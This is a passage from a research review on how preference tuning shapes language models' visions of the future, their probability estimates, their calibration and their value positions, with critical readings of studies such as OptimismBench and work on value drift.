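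Gemini differed most from the others. Only one of its 36 descriptions touched on traditional culture or religion, compared with 22 of ChatGPT's and 15 of DeepSeek's. Its answers were also shorter, which left less room for any theme. Otherwise Lantta found the three models' ideas about the future extremely similar, even though DeepSeek is Chinese. A quirk of one company's tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the similarity. Tuning in general still could, since all three companies tune their models and may reward similar qualities.

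Lantta concludes that the descriptions vary in their details but are limited in their themes. The thesis's counts for each combination of the six themes give a less clear picture. Of the 64 possible combinations, 32 appeared, and the effective number is about 21, which isn't obviously narrow for 108 texts. The same texts vary much less in their attitude to technology, which features in practically all of them and is nearly always a force for good. Lantta calls this a "meta-level theme", along with a general approval of cultural diversity. The descriptions therefore differ a good deal in what people do, such as meditating or moving to Mars, but very little in the role they give technology in driving history.

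Steering may also have limits. Lantta discusses an experiment by Sarah Cooney, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT to imagine different worlds. One prompt named Pope Francis and referred to an encyclical, a papal letter on doctrine, but the answer did not engage with religion at all. A single answer from an old model is weak evidence, but such a failure would matter to the devout farming community that wants to see its own future described.

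### New technology and old institutions

Lantta's themes do not cover who governs or what the law allows. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, chose an example about political change. Iranian schoolgirls had been central to the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests against compulsory hijab and other restrictions. Fazelpour and Magnani asked the image generator DALL-E, through ChatGPT, for pictures of Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040. The pictures showed holographic tablets, drones and green architecture, but no change in the existing political norms.

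This rests on very few images. Fazelpour and Magnani show two, along with two of the longer prompts that the system wrote for itself, and do not give the total number of images. They call the exercise an informal test. If DALL-E left out the headscarves in 30 per cent of such pictures, both pictures in a sample of two would still include them about half the time.

The longer prompts are more informative than the pictures. When a user types a short request, a language model first expands it into a detailed description, and DALL-E draws from that. The request about the schoolgirls did not mention clothing, but one expansion added "modern and stylish hijabs" and the other added hijabs with interactive displays. At least part of the pattern therefore arose in the text, and training an image model on people's choices between pictures cannot explain that part. Other possible causes include the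 language model's training data, its tuning, and any instructions the company gave it for expanding requests. Fazelpour and Magnani suggest another, that cautious safeguards may treat new technology as a more neutral subject than political change.

Like "describe society in 2050", the request could be asking for a forecast or for a range of possible futures. The hijabs are defensible as a forecast that current law will continue, but pictures of possible futures should include some in which the protesters got what they wanted. Fazelpour and Magnani worry that people who never see such pictures will find that future harder to imagine, which they call an aspirational harm.

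In *Composing New Urban Futures with AI*, Littlefield attributes this sort of conservatism to the training data. A model that learns from old texts and pictures tends to repeat old assumptions, an effect that Emily Bender and colleagues named "value lock" in 2021. If the training data is the main cause, a base model should show the same conservatism, and changing the tuning would do little to remove it.

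Littlefield's pictures show that users can sometimes overcome image generators' tendency to repeat the past. Littlefield, who co-founded a street-safety group in Provo, Utah, used DALL-E 2 to edit photographs of real streets there. The tool added highways to some and walking paths, native plants or water features to others. These are quite different futures for one town, but Littlefield already had alternatives in mind and knew how to ask for them. They are also changes to the built environment, like the solar panels on the Iranian school. Nobody has systematically tested whether image generators depict changes in the law as readily.

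### One plot for 236 countries

The same preference for continuity appears in fiction. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with the nationality changed for each country.

One plot dominated the stories. The main character lives in a small town or village, or returns there from the city. The community has lost touch with its traditions or faces a threat such as a drought or a property developer. The character organises a festival or a similar event, the community revives, and the character stays. The American version has railway stations and harvest festivals, and in the Norwegian one a forest spirit warns of an imbalance with nature. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones learn the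 traditional dances.

Even the wars in these stories tend to end this way. Soldiers sometimes appear in the Palestinian stories, but the villagers respond by painting murals, holding vigils and planting olive trees. In one story, years of protest and art lead to a peace agreement that lets the villagers return home from a refugee camp. In the Israeli stories, the opponent is usually a developer or a few masked people, and a friendship between neighbours wins over the doubters.

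Rettberg and Wigers read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, sampled many others, and used word counts for the rest. They do not report what share of the stories follow the plot, but they found that the content began to repeat after about ten stories for each country. The titles are firmer evidence of repetition, since 23 of the 50 American stories have titles beginning "The Last Train" and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones are called "The Whispering Pines".

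These stories are not forecasts, and the prompt does not mention the future. They are relevant because any account of a changed society needs some idea of how societies change. A model whose stories nearly always resolve conflict through reconciliation and restored tradition may seldom describe a future that came about because one side won, such as one in which a long strike ended private ownership of the railways. Lantta's results suggest that this pattern only partly extends to descriptions of the future. The descriptions of 2050 were mostly harmonious, but the preferable ones included changes in values, such as a society that puts relationships before possessions.

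Rettberg and Wigers have no matching set of human stories to show how unusual this sameness is, but they point out that the best-known Norwegian folk tales have almost the opposite plot. The hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never goes back. They also note that the American version resembles the formula of Hallmark's television films. According to a *New York Times* count, the main character returns to a home town in 40 per cent of 424 such films.

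*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compares stories written by GPT-4 with stories written by people, sorting them according to how the characters' fortunes rise and fall.

| Course of the story | Human stories | GPT-4 stories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steady decline | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

A fall followed by a recovery was the most common pattern in both the human stories and GPT-4's, but it accounted for more than half of GPT-4's. GPT-4's stories were therefore happier and more alike than the human ones. The paper suggests RLHF as a possible reason, because it may push a model towards a positive, helpful manner, but the comparison does not include GPT-4's base model.

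The causes of the single plot in gpt-4o-mini are equally open. Hallmark plot summaries and self-published romances may be in its training data. Developers filter violent and sexual material out of that data, and safety training then discourages more of it, which removes much of what novels are about. Rettberg and Wigers think that the blandness of the Israeli and Palestinian stories probably comes from both deliberate filtering and the model itself. (They also describe the model as trained by reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, but that description belongs to OpenAI's separate o-series of reasoning models.)

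The prompt could also be responsible. Rettberg and Wigers included the word "potential" because in early tests without it the model often summarised existing novels. When they later left it out, the model usually wrote in the language of the country concerned. One word can change the output a lot, and asking for a nationality's story may itself lead the model to write about folklore and heritage. All the stories also come from one small, cheap model, so they cannot show how widespread the plot is.

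### Scenarios that ignore the date

An earlier study, *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023), compared models' writing about the future with human writing. Kozachek collected 1,080 scenarios for Europe from 238 reports by public institutions. Each scenario was about a sentence long and concerned a topic such as education or ecology. Kozachek then had the models write sets of the same size. She first trained two versions of GPT-3 on the human scenarios, but gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only a few examples in the prompt.

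Forty-two experts in foresight, AI and language processing rated a sample of 20 scenarios without knowing their sources, and did worse than chance at identifying whether a human or a machine had written them. Human-made scenarios received an average of 11.2 votes for "human-made" and 21.0 for "machine-generated", whereas GPT-3's received 19.3 and 14.0. Kozachek concludes that experts cannot tell the two apart. But if the experts had been guessing, the votes should have split about the same way for every source. They may have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion, perhaps because they expected human writing to be smoother than it is. With only 20 scenarios, the choice of examples could also have produced the result.

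The models' vocabularies were much smaller than the human one:

| Source | Different words in the set | Average length in characters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human reports | 4,002 | 148 |
| GPT-3, four rounds of training | 2,834 | 162 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,331 | 135 |
| GPT-4 | 2,261 | 128 |
| GPT-3, six rounds of training | 1,820 | 104 |

Length cannot explain the whole gap, because one version of GPT-3 wrote longer scenarios than people did and still used 29 per cent fewer different words. A fairer objection is that the human scenarios came from hundreds of reports with many authors, so this compares one model with many people. That comparison is still relevant if the concern is what happens when many people consult the same model.

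The table is weak evidence that preference tuning had an effect. GPT-3 was a base model before Kozachek trained it, while OpenAI had used RLHF on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the two versions of GPT-3 differ from each other by more than the better one differs from GPT-4, so two extra passes through the same examples apparently mattered more than all the differences between GPT-3 and GPT-4, including RLHF. The prompts also differed, and a count of words is a poor measure of how many futures the scenarios describe.

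Kozachek found that none of the models distinguished between 2030, 2040 and 2050. Asked about ecology in each of those years, GPT-3.5 wrote the same sentence three times, saying that renewable hydrogen had transformed transport and energy. GPT-4 changed a few words, calling hydrogen "mainstream" in 2030 and "vital" in 2040. Such answers are little help to a planner, who needs to know what happens first and what follows from it.

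The set-up may have encouraged this repetition. The sample scenarios in the prompt did not mention a year, and a single sentence leaves little room to explain how 2050 differs from 2030. Kozachek's global settings also restricted sampling to the most likely tokens that together held half the probability, which cuts off most unusual continuations. Kozachek doesn't say how often the repetition occurred or how much the human scenarios changed from one decade to the next. All these models are now several generations old. Lantta's descriptions are much longer but concern only 2050, so they can't show whether newer models handle dates better.

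Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) explain in *Polyscene* that a typical scenario workshop produces three to five narratives. Participants often combine the two factors they consider most uncertain into four futures, and they tend to favour futures that feel familiar. A chatbot that describes four societies may therefore match the workshop it replaces. But asking the same chatbot again may well produce the same four, while a second workshop with different participants might choose other factors.

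### The missing before-and-after test

These studies all found that models often depict technological progress, harmony and familiar institutions, but none shows that tuning is the reason. Most research of this kind appears as preprints, and none of these preprints seems to have given a base model and its tuned versions the same prompts about the future.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions by having both continue Reddit conversations, a task that suits base models because it doesn't require them to act as assistants. In every pair, the base model's continuations varied more in both wording and meaning. Researchers could apply the same method to online discussions about the coming decades.

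Other work has compared models before and after tuning on related subjects. *OptimismBench* (2026) covers eleven pairs of base and chat models, but it asks them for probabilities instead of descriptions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Llama 3.1 70B questionnaires about what the world is like now. After tuning, the model's scores fell below the range of human norms for the beliefs that the world is good, safe and alive. If descriptions of 2050 changed in the same way, tuning would make them gloomier, whereas the hopeful futures that Lantta collected might suggest the opposite. The result comes from a single pair of models, and a model's questionnaire answers may not match the outlook of its stories, but it is a reason not to assume that the optimism comes from tuning.

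Cost and access explain part of the gap. OpenAI and Google have not released the base versions of the models in these studies. DeepSeek has published the base model of V3, so researchers could repeat a third of Lantta's study with it, though running a model of that size is expensive. The smaller Olmo 3 models would be cheaper to run, and their checkpoints would show at which stage of training any change occurred.

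Deciding what to count is harder. Lantta's six themes would be a start, but they leave out government, property, family and how a society came to be as it is. For narrow subjects, a computer can list the alternatives in advance. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe a program that takes a starting situation and a set of rules and finds every outcome that a limited number of events could bring about, without ranking them by likelihood. Starting from the relations among six countries in January 2021 and allowing up to five events, it found eight outcomes. Together, these included all three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years. A researcher could count how many of the eight a language model describes before and after tuning. Nobody has comparable rules for whole societies, so people would have to sort the descriptions by hand, without knowing which checkpoint produced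 each one.

The samples would also have to be larger. Suppose a society without private landlords appears in 10 per cent of a base model's answers and 2 per cent of the tuned model's. In 200 answers from each, it should appear about 20 times and 4 times, a clear difference. Lantta collected 12 answers from each model for each type of future. In samples of that size, such a society would probably appear once or twice before tuning and not at all afterwards, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

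## Experiments on probability estimates about future outcomes

A model also depicts the future when it estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a congestion charge cutting traffic. Probabilities are much easier to compare before and after tuning than descriptions of 2050. Researchers have therefore run the matched test on probabilities, but apparently nobody has run it on descriptions.

### Asking about success and failure separately

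*OptimismBench* relies on the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent. It consists of 60 invented scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the probability that the student passes the exam and, separately, the probability that the student does not. The score, called skew, is

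skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. The paper calls a model optimistic if its average skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

In the paper's opening example, a model gives a start-up a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure, leaving 15 points unassigned. The failure estimate implies an 85 per cent chance of success, so the skew is 70 − 85 = −15. Because the skew is negative, the answer counts as pessimistic, even though the model rates success as far more likely than failure.

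This odd result arises because the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100. Swapping the two answers doesn't change the score, so a model that gave the start-up a 15 per cent chance of success and a 70 per cent chance of failure would also score −15. A model that gave every venture a 95 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of failure would score 0. Skew therefore shows whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 100 per cent. It measures optimism only if the answers about failure are roughly right, so that any excess comes from the answers about success.

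Of 16 finished models from eight companies, 14 had positive skews, from 4.2 to 16.6 points. The two exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), though the company's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. For six models, the paper also reports how far the average answers about success and failure were from 50, which gives these averages:

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew |
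|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success. The gap was wider for Haiku and Gemini Pro than for Sonnet, the "pessimist". The paper attributes GPT-5.4-mini's score to the model inflating both answers rather than to optimism about outcomes, and the same explanation could apply to other models.

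Earlier studies of forecasting found similar patterns and did not attribute them to a model's outlook. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to well below 1, which the paper interprets as a bias towards low numbers. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found that forecasts leaned towards "yes" and compared this to acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". A positive skew may therefore arise because a model raises the probability of whatever outcome the question names, good or bad.

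### How stable the skew is

When a scenario stated the relevant probability, such as a 25 per cent admission rate, every model reported it correctly. The skew appeared only when models had to make their own estimates. The skew kept the same sign under three versions of the instructions and at two temperatures. It barely changed when the scenario was about "you" or "a close friend" instead of "a person", which is evidence against flattery as the cause. A warning that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points, but its skew stayed positive. Most of these checks covered only one or two models.

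The estimates themselves were easier to change. Adding one encouraging or discouraging sentence, for example about whether a founder had run a company before, made a difference of about 20 points to GPT-5.4's estimates and 26 to Claude Sonnet's. Both figures exceed the largest skew among the 16 models.

Changing the type of question could even reverse the sign of the score. In a pilot with ten scenarios, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. Six had negative scores, which the paper interprets as caution. But the lowest score, −70 for Llama 3.3 70B, means that the model's two ratings added up to only 30 out of 100, so on average it endorsed neither option.

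### Eleven models before and after tuning

*OptimismBench* also compares the skews of eleven base models with those of their tuned versions:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
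| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The skew was lower after tuning in all five Qwen pairs and higher in all four Llama pairs. Both models in a pair have the same architecture and pretraining, so tuning is the most likely cause. The paper suggests that Alibaba's rewards for Qwen gave more weight to truthfulness and Meta's rewards for Llama gave more weight to helpfulness, but it does not test this. It also says that tuning compressed Qwen's bias, but this is true of only three of the five pairs. In the other two, which are the smallest Qwen3 models, the skew moved further from zero.

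Some of the base models' scores are unreliable because base models often fail to reply in the fixed computer-readable format that the task required. The researchers could read only 58 to 63 per cent of the answers from the two larger Llama base models and 11 per cent of those from Mistral's, so the Mistral result means little. Formatting failures can't explain the whole Llama pattern, though, because at least 91 per cent of the smaller Llama base models' answers were readable and those models shifted even more. But the 1B base model's two answers added up to only about 66 on average, so it may have been barely able to do the task.

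On average, tuning raised the Llama models' skew by 25 points and lowered the Qwen models' by 12. Since skew adds two answers together, a typical Llama estimate rose by about 13 points and a typical Qwen estimate fell by about 6. Tuning therefore tilted the estimates in a direction that depended on the developer. It is less clear whether the tilt favours good outcomes, because the comparison gives only the combined skew. The tuned Llama models may have given higher probabilities to success, to failure or to both.

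### Confidence before and after tuning

*OptimismBench* uses invented scenarios, so it cannot show whether any estimate is correct. Calibration studies use questions with known answers, which makes this check possible. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A model that is always 90 per cent confident but right 70 per cent of the time has an error of 0.20.

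Most comparisons find that tuning makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also increased the calibration error by 0.13, and putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 0.03. These figures are based on the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters. When the researchers asked the models for a percentage instead, the average calibration error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in the chat format.

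Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found a larger effect on a harder test. Tuning raised the error of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell slightly. On a set of difficult science questions, average confidence rose from around 40 per cent to over 90 per cent.

Overconfidence of this kind can also make answers less varied. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95 per cent. Tuned models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors as their base models. Longer answers could explain part of the increase, since predictable filler words raise the average, but tuned models still gave 4 to 14 times as many when both completed the same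 bare text. When they sampled ten new answers to the questions that had produced these errors, 68 per cent of the errors came back unchanged, so repeating a question is a poor way to find out whether a tuned model is guessing.

#### Calibration in a set of answers

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. This method is closer to asking for a hundred descriptions of 2050. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated. If about 70 per cent of a base model's answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was right about 70 per cent of the time. In a family of three models built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was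 badly miscalibrated.

They attribute this to the training objective. Suppose that, on some set of questions, 70 per cent of a model's answers agree, but the shared answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could predict its training text better by moving some probability away from its most common answers, and pretraining tends to make such simple improvements. Instruction tuning has the same objective, so it can make the same correction. RLHF and DPO instead reward preferred answers, and their objectives do not ensure that how often a model gives an answer matches that answer's chance of being right.

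The evidence for this calibration comes from trivia and mathematics, and nobody can score descriptions of 2050 yet. If the calibration also held for the distant future, a hundred descriptions from a base model would give readers a rough guide to the odds, and preference tuning could make that guide less accurate.

#### Results that point the other way

Tuning sometimes improves calibration. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, compared eight pairs of small models on sorting 500 voice-assistant requests into 60 types. Tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. The calibration error of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.17 to 0.07, whereas Hu and colleagues saw it rise from 0.06 to 0.45 for the same pair of models.

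The two studies used different tasks and measured confidence differently. Ganesh and colleagues had the models write out a label without giving them any examples, and they describe their measure of confidence as approximate. The base model was also much worse calibrated in their test than in Hu's, so tuning had more room to improve it. The result is a good reason not to claim that tuning always harms calibration, but it comes from a single dataset and provides little evidence about forecasts.

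*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were usually overconfident about real events, especially those they rated as likely. One Qwen model gave near-certain probabilities to events that happened about half the time. But when given a narrative prompt instead of a direct question, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of 50 per cent to events that happened 80 per cent of the time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scored six models on 3,000 prediction-market questions with known outcomes and found that newer or larger Claude models were not significantly more accurate. Neither paper isolates the effect of tuning, because both compare finished models.

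Training can also improve forecasts if it rewards good ones, so the effect of tuning on probabilities depends heavily on what the training rewards. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 2,100 forecasting questions improved a small Qwen model's calibration. On 265 new questions, the trained model had a lower calibration error than any of the leading commercial models tested.

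### Research proposals

In another comparison, tuning made almost no difference to optimism. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked models whether the planned experiments were sound. Reviewers of the full papers had rated 458 of the proposals as weak. On average, twelve finished models approved 74 per cent of these. The reviewers had seen results that the models had not, but the models were still optimistic compared with experts who judged a subset of the proposals without the results.

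Ho and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5 35B to find out whether tuning was responsible. The base model rejected 19.0 per cent of the weak proposals and approved 92.5 per cent of the strong ones, while the tuned model rejected 19.2 per cent and approved 92.8 per cent. When instructed to reject anything not clearly strong, the base model approved only 3.4 per cent of the strong proposals and the tuned model approved 17.2 per cent, so tuning made the model less responsive to the instruction to be strict.

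This result comes from one pair of models, and judging a method is different from predicting an outcome, because a flawed experiment can still reach the right conclusion. Even so, it shows that a tuned model's optimism can already be present in its base model. The same may be true of the optimism in the descriptions of 2050 that Lantta collected.

### Why a probability cannot count futures

The models in the eleven pairs in *OptimismBench* did not converge on the same expectations after tuning, although a shared tilt could have had that effect. The standard deviation of their skews was about 15 points both before and after tuning. The finished models also disagreed about public policy, the subject closest to social change. On ten scenarios about topics such as zoning and congestion pricing, GPT-5.4's skew was +11.0 and Claude Sonnet's was −11.6.

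A single probability also does not measure how many different futures a model can describe. Suppose a base model gives a 50 per cent chance that most people will work a four-day week in 2050, and its tuned version gives 70 per cent. The tuned model might describe ten different societies with a four-day week, or the same one every time. Researchers could get closer to measuring this range by giving a model a list of societies, asking for the probability of each and computing the effective number. But the list might include societies that the model would never have mentioned unprompted.

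## Evidence on values and social arrangements

A description of society in 2050 has to settle questions that no forecast can answer, such as whether elders should run a village or whether people owe more to their families than to their own plans. Researchers have tested models on such questions far more often than on descriptions of the future, and some have tracked how the same model's answers change during tuning. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's answers to questions about values lost most of their variety, but could not tell which positions had disappeared. To identify the missing positions, researchers need questions whose possible answers they have already sorted by value.

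### Training a model to take one side

Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 questions from CDEval, a test based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference. Each question presents an everyday decision and two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. For example, a traveller can plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
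|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Everyone has an equal voice | Leaders have the greater say |
| Individualism | Duties to the group | Personal choice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Predictability |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and status |
| Long-term orientation | Past and present commitments | Thrift for future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restraint | Enjoyment |

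The training was deliberately one-sided. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which made twelve copies per model. They used instruction tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept back every question about work or family, and a third of the rest, for three tests:

- **Default:** the model gets a question with no guidance, and the researchers record whether it picks the trained side.
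- **Steerability:** the prompt describes one side as a principle and tells the model to follow it. The model passes a question only if it can follow either side when told to.
- **Recognition:** the prompt describes one side and asks which action expresses it. Again, the model has to be right about both sides.

A model that guessed at random would pass the steerability and recognition tests about 25 per cent of the time, and one that always picked the same action would never pass. Instruction tuning changed Llama 3.1 as follows.

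| Test | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% |

The default starts at 50 per cent only because the average covers training in both directions. Steerability had fallen to 27 per cent after only 48 of more than 1,300 training steps. The copies also picked the trained side 99 per cent of the time on questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

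A model that defaulted to one side sometimes remained steerable. After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side almost every time at every setting of β, the inverse temperature. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80 per cent at the lowest setting, which kept the model closest to its starting point, but both fell below 25 per cent at the highest.

In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues also tried weaker training signals by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 per cent of the questions. At the highest β, the model took the trained side by default 92 per cent of the time with unanimous data, 93 per cent with a 75-to-25 split and 70 per cent with a 55-to-45 split. With the 75-to-25 data, the reward model had learned the majority's side as a general rule and applied it to nearly every question. This agrees with the theory that tuning can turn a modest majority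 in the data into nearly all of a model's answers. The exact percentages are less reliable than they look, because the tuned models in the unanimous runs put on average no more than 41 per cent of their probability on the two answer letters. The test therefore measured a preference within a minority of their output.

### Failing to recognise the other view

Losing the ability to recognise the other view is worse than having a one-sided default, because a user can correct a default with one sentence. If a model recognises the other view but refuses to express it, the user at least sees the refusal. A model that cannot tell the two views apart may present its trained view as the other one. If asked for the 2050 that a close-knit village hopes for, it might describe young people leaving to follow their own careers and call that community life. Only readers who already know such villages would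 notice the mistake. The loss also makes correction harder, since a model cannot usefully check its draft against a stated principle if it can't tell which answer fits the principle.

When steering failed in these experiments, recognition had usually failed too. Refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures.

The models appeared to have lost less, however, when they answered in their own words. Dierking and colleagues also removed the answer options and had another model score Llama's free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means full agreement with the requested side and 4 is neutral. When Llama was told to take the untrained side, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so copies that hardly ever chose that side in multiple-choice questions still generally argued for it in free-form answers. Because the training used only multiple-choice questions, part of the apparent loss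 may be a habit of picking one kind of option whatever the prompt asks. Recognition also returned quickly after a little further training, which suggests that the models had not forgotten the other view.

A second experiment, with American survey questions, did not reproduce the loss of recognition. Training the model towards very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans lowered steerability on new political questions from 46 to 31 per cent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. Recognition had started so low that it had little room to fall.

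These experiments show what one-sided pressure can do. Dierking and colleagues state that the results do not describe deployed models. A company's training data cover many goals, and no company is known to train its assistant to favour hierarchy, say, in every answer. How far the results apply to real products depends on how one-sided ordinary training data are.

### Values in ordinary training data

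*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through tuning on widely used public data. At each checkpoint, the models answered 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

Instruction tuning changed the models' positions early, and the direction depended on the data. A small Llama model became 38 points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration when trained on WildChat conversations, and 15 points more likely to give a supportive one when trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples. About 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, so these shifts were unintended.

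Preference tuning had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style but seldom in position. They call the changes minimal, but that is true of only some of their results. Across three topics and three tuning methods, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 1 to 27 points, and neutral answers became less common every time. When the researchers built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO moved the models much further. RLHF still barely moved them, which the researchers attribute to the KL penalty.

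Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the balance of opinion in the training data to test how closely a model follows it. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They then tuned three base models with five sequences of instruction tuning, DPO and GRPO.

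On reworded versions of questions from the training data, every training sequence exaggerated the imbalance in that data. If 70 per cent of the examples gave the Democratic answer, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70 per cent of the questions. The main score counts only a model's most likely answer, which by itself turns a 70-to-30 split into 100 to 0, but the pattern remained when the researchers used the full probabilities. The exaggeration was weakest when GRPO came last, and stronger when the sequence ended with DPO or used instruction tuning alone. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the proportions in their training data.

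Liu and colleagues also undid the imbalance with a second round of instruction tuning on evenly split data, but DPO on the same data left models near their starting positions. Other models became more partisan when they learned from a partisan model's answers to mathematics problems unrelated to politics. Models from different companies could therefore come to share values without any shared training text about values.

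### Societies without farm workers

Values also affect who appears in an imagined society. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025), eight models each invented at least 1,100 social roles and then held group chats in character. The researchers sorted the roles by occupation and compared the mix with the world's workforce and with how often books mention each kind of job.

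| Occupation | World's workers | Roles the models invented | Job mentions in books |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6–62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers | 40.2% | 0.7–6.4% | 1.7% |

"Elementary" jobs include cleaning and labouring. If models populate their depictions of 2050 in the same way, these will include plenty of architects and software engineers but almost nobody who grows food. Few characters would then be in a position to take part in disputes over land or a labourer's wages.

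Bian and colleagues trace this pattern to books, which mention professionals about thirty times as often as farm and elementary workers. If they are right, a base model should depict much the same people, and preference tuning would not be needed to explain the pattern. But they did not test a base model, and counts from books are only a proxy for counts from the models' training text.

The chats also differed from two collections of conversations between paid online workers. Consecutive messages were more alike and more positive, the models used fewer words of disagreement, and the first topic tended to dominate the rest of the chat. In tests with one Llama model and up to 32 participants, larger groups became more uniform and more cheerful. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner, were closer to the human conversations, and o3 was no more positive than people in one of the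 two collections.

Bian and colleagues suggest that preference data helps explain the tone of the chats. In two public datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback, higher-rated answers were more positive and closer in meaning to the prompt. Training on such ratings could well make a model more cheerful, but it explains the repetition less well, because an answer can stay close to its prompt and still differ from other answers. Bian and colleagues describe these links as correlations. The human chats are also an imperfect comparison because they were friendly conversations between strangers, while some of the simulated chats were debates, which were the most repetitive kind.

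### Smaller differences between societies

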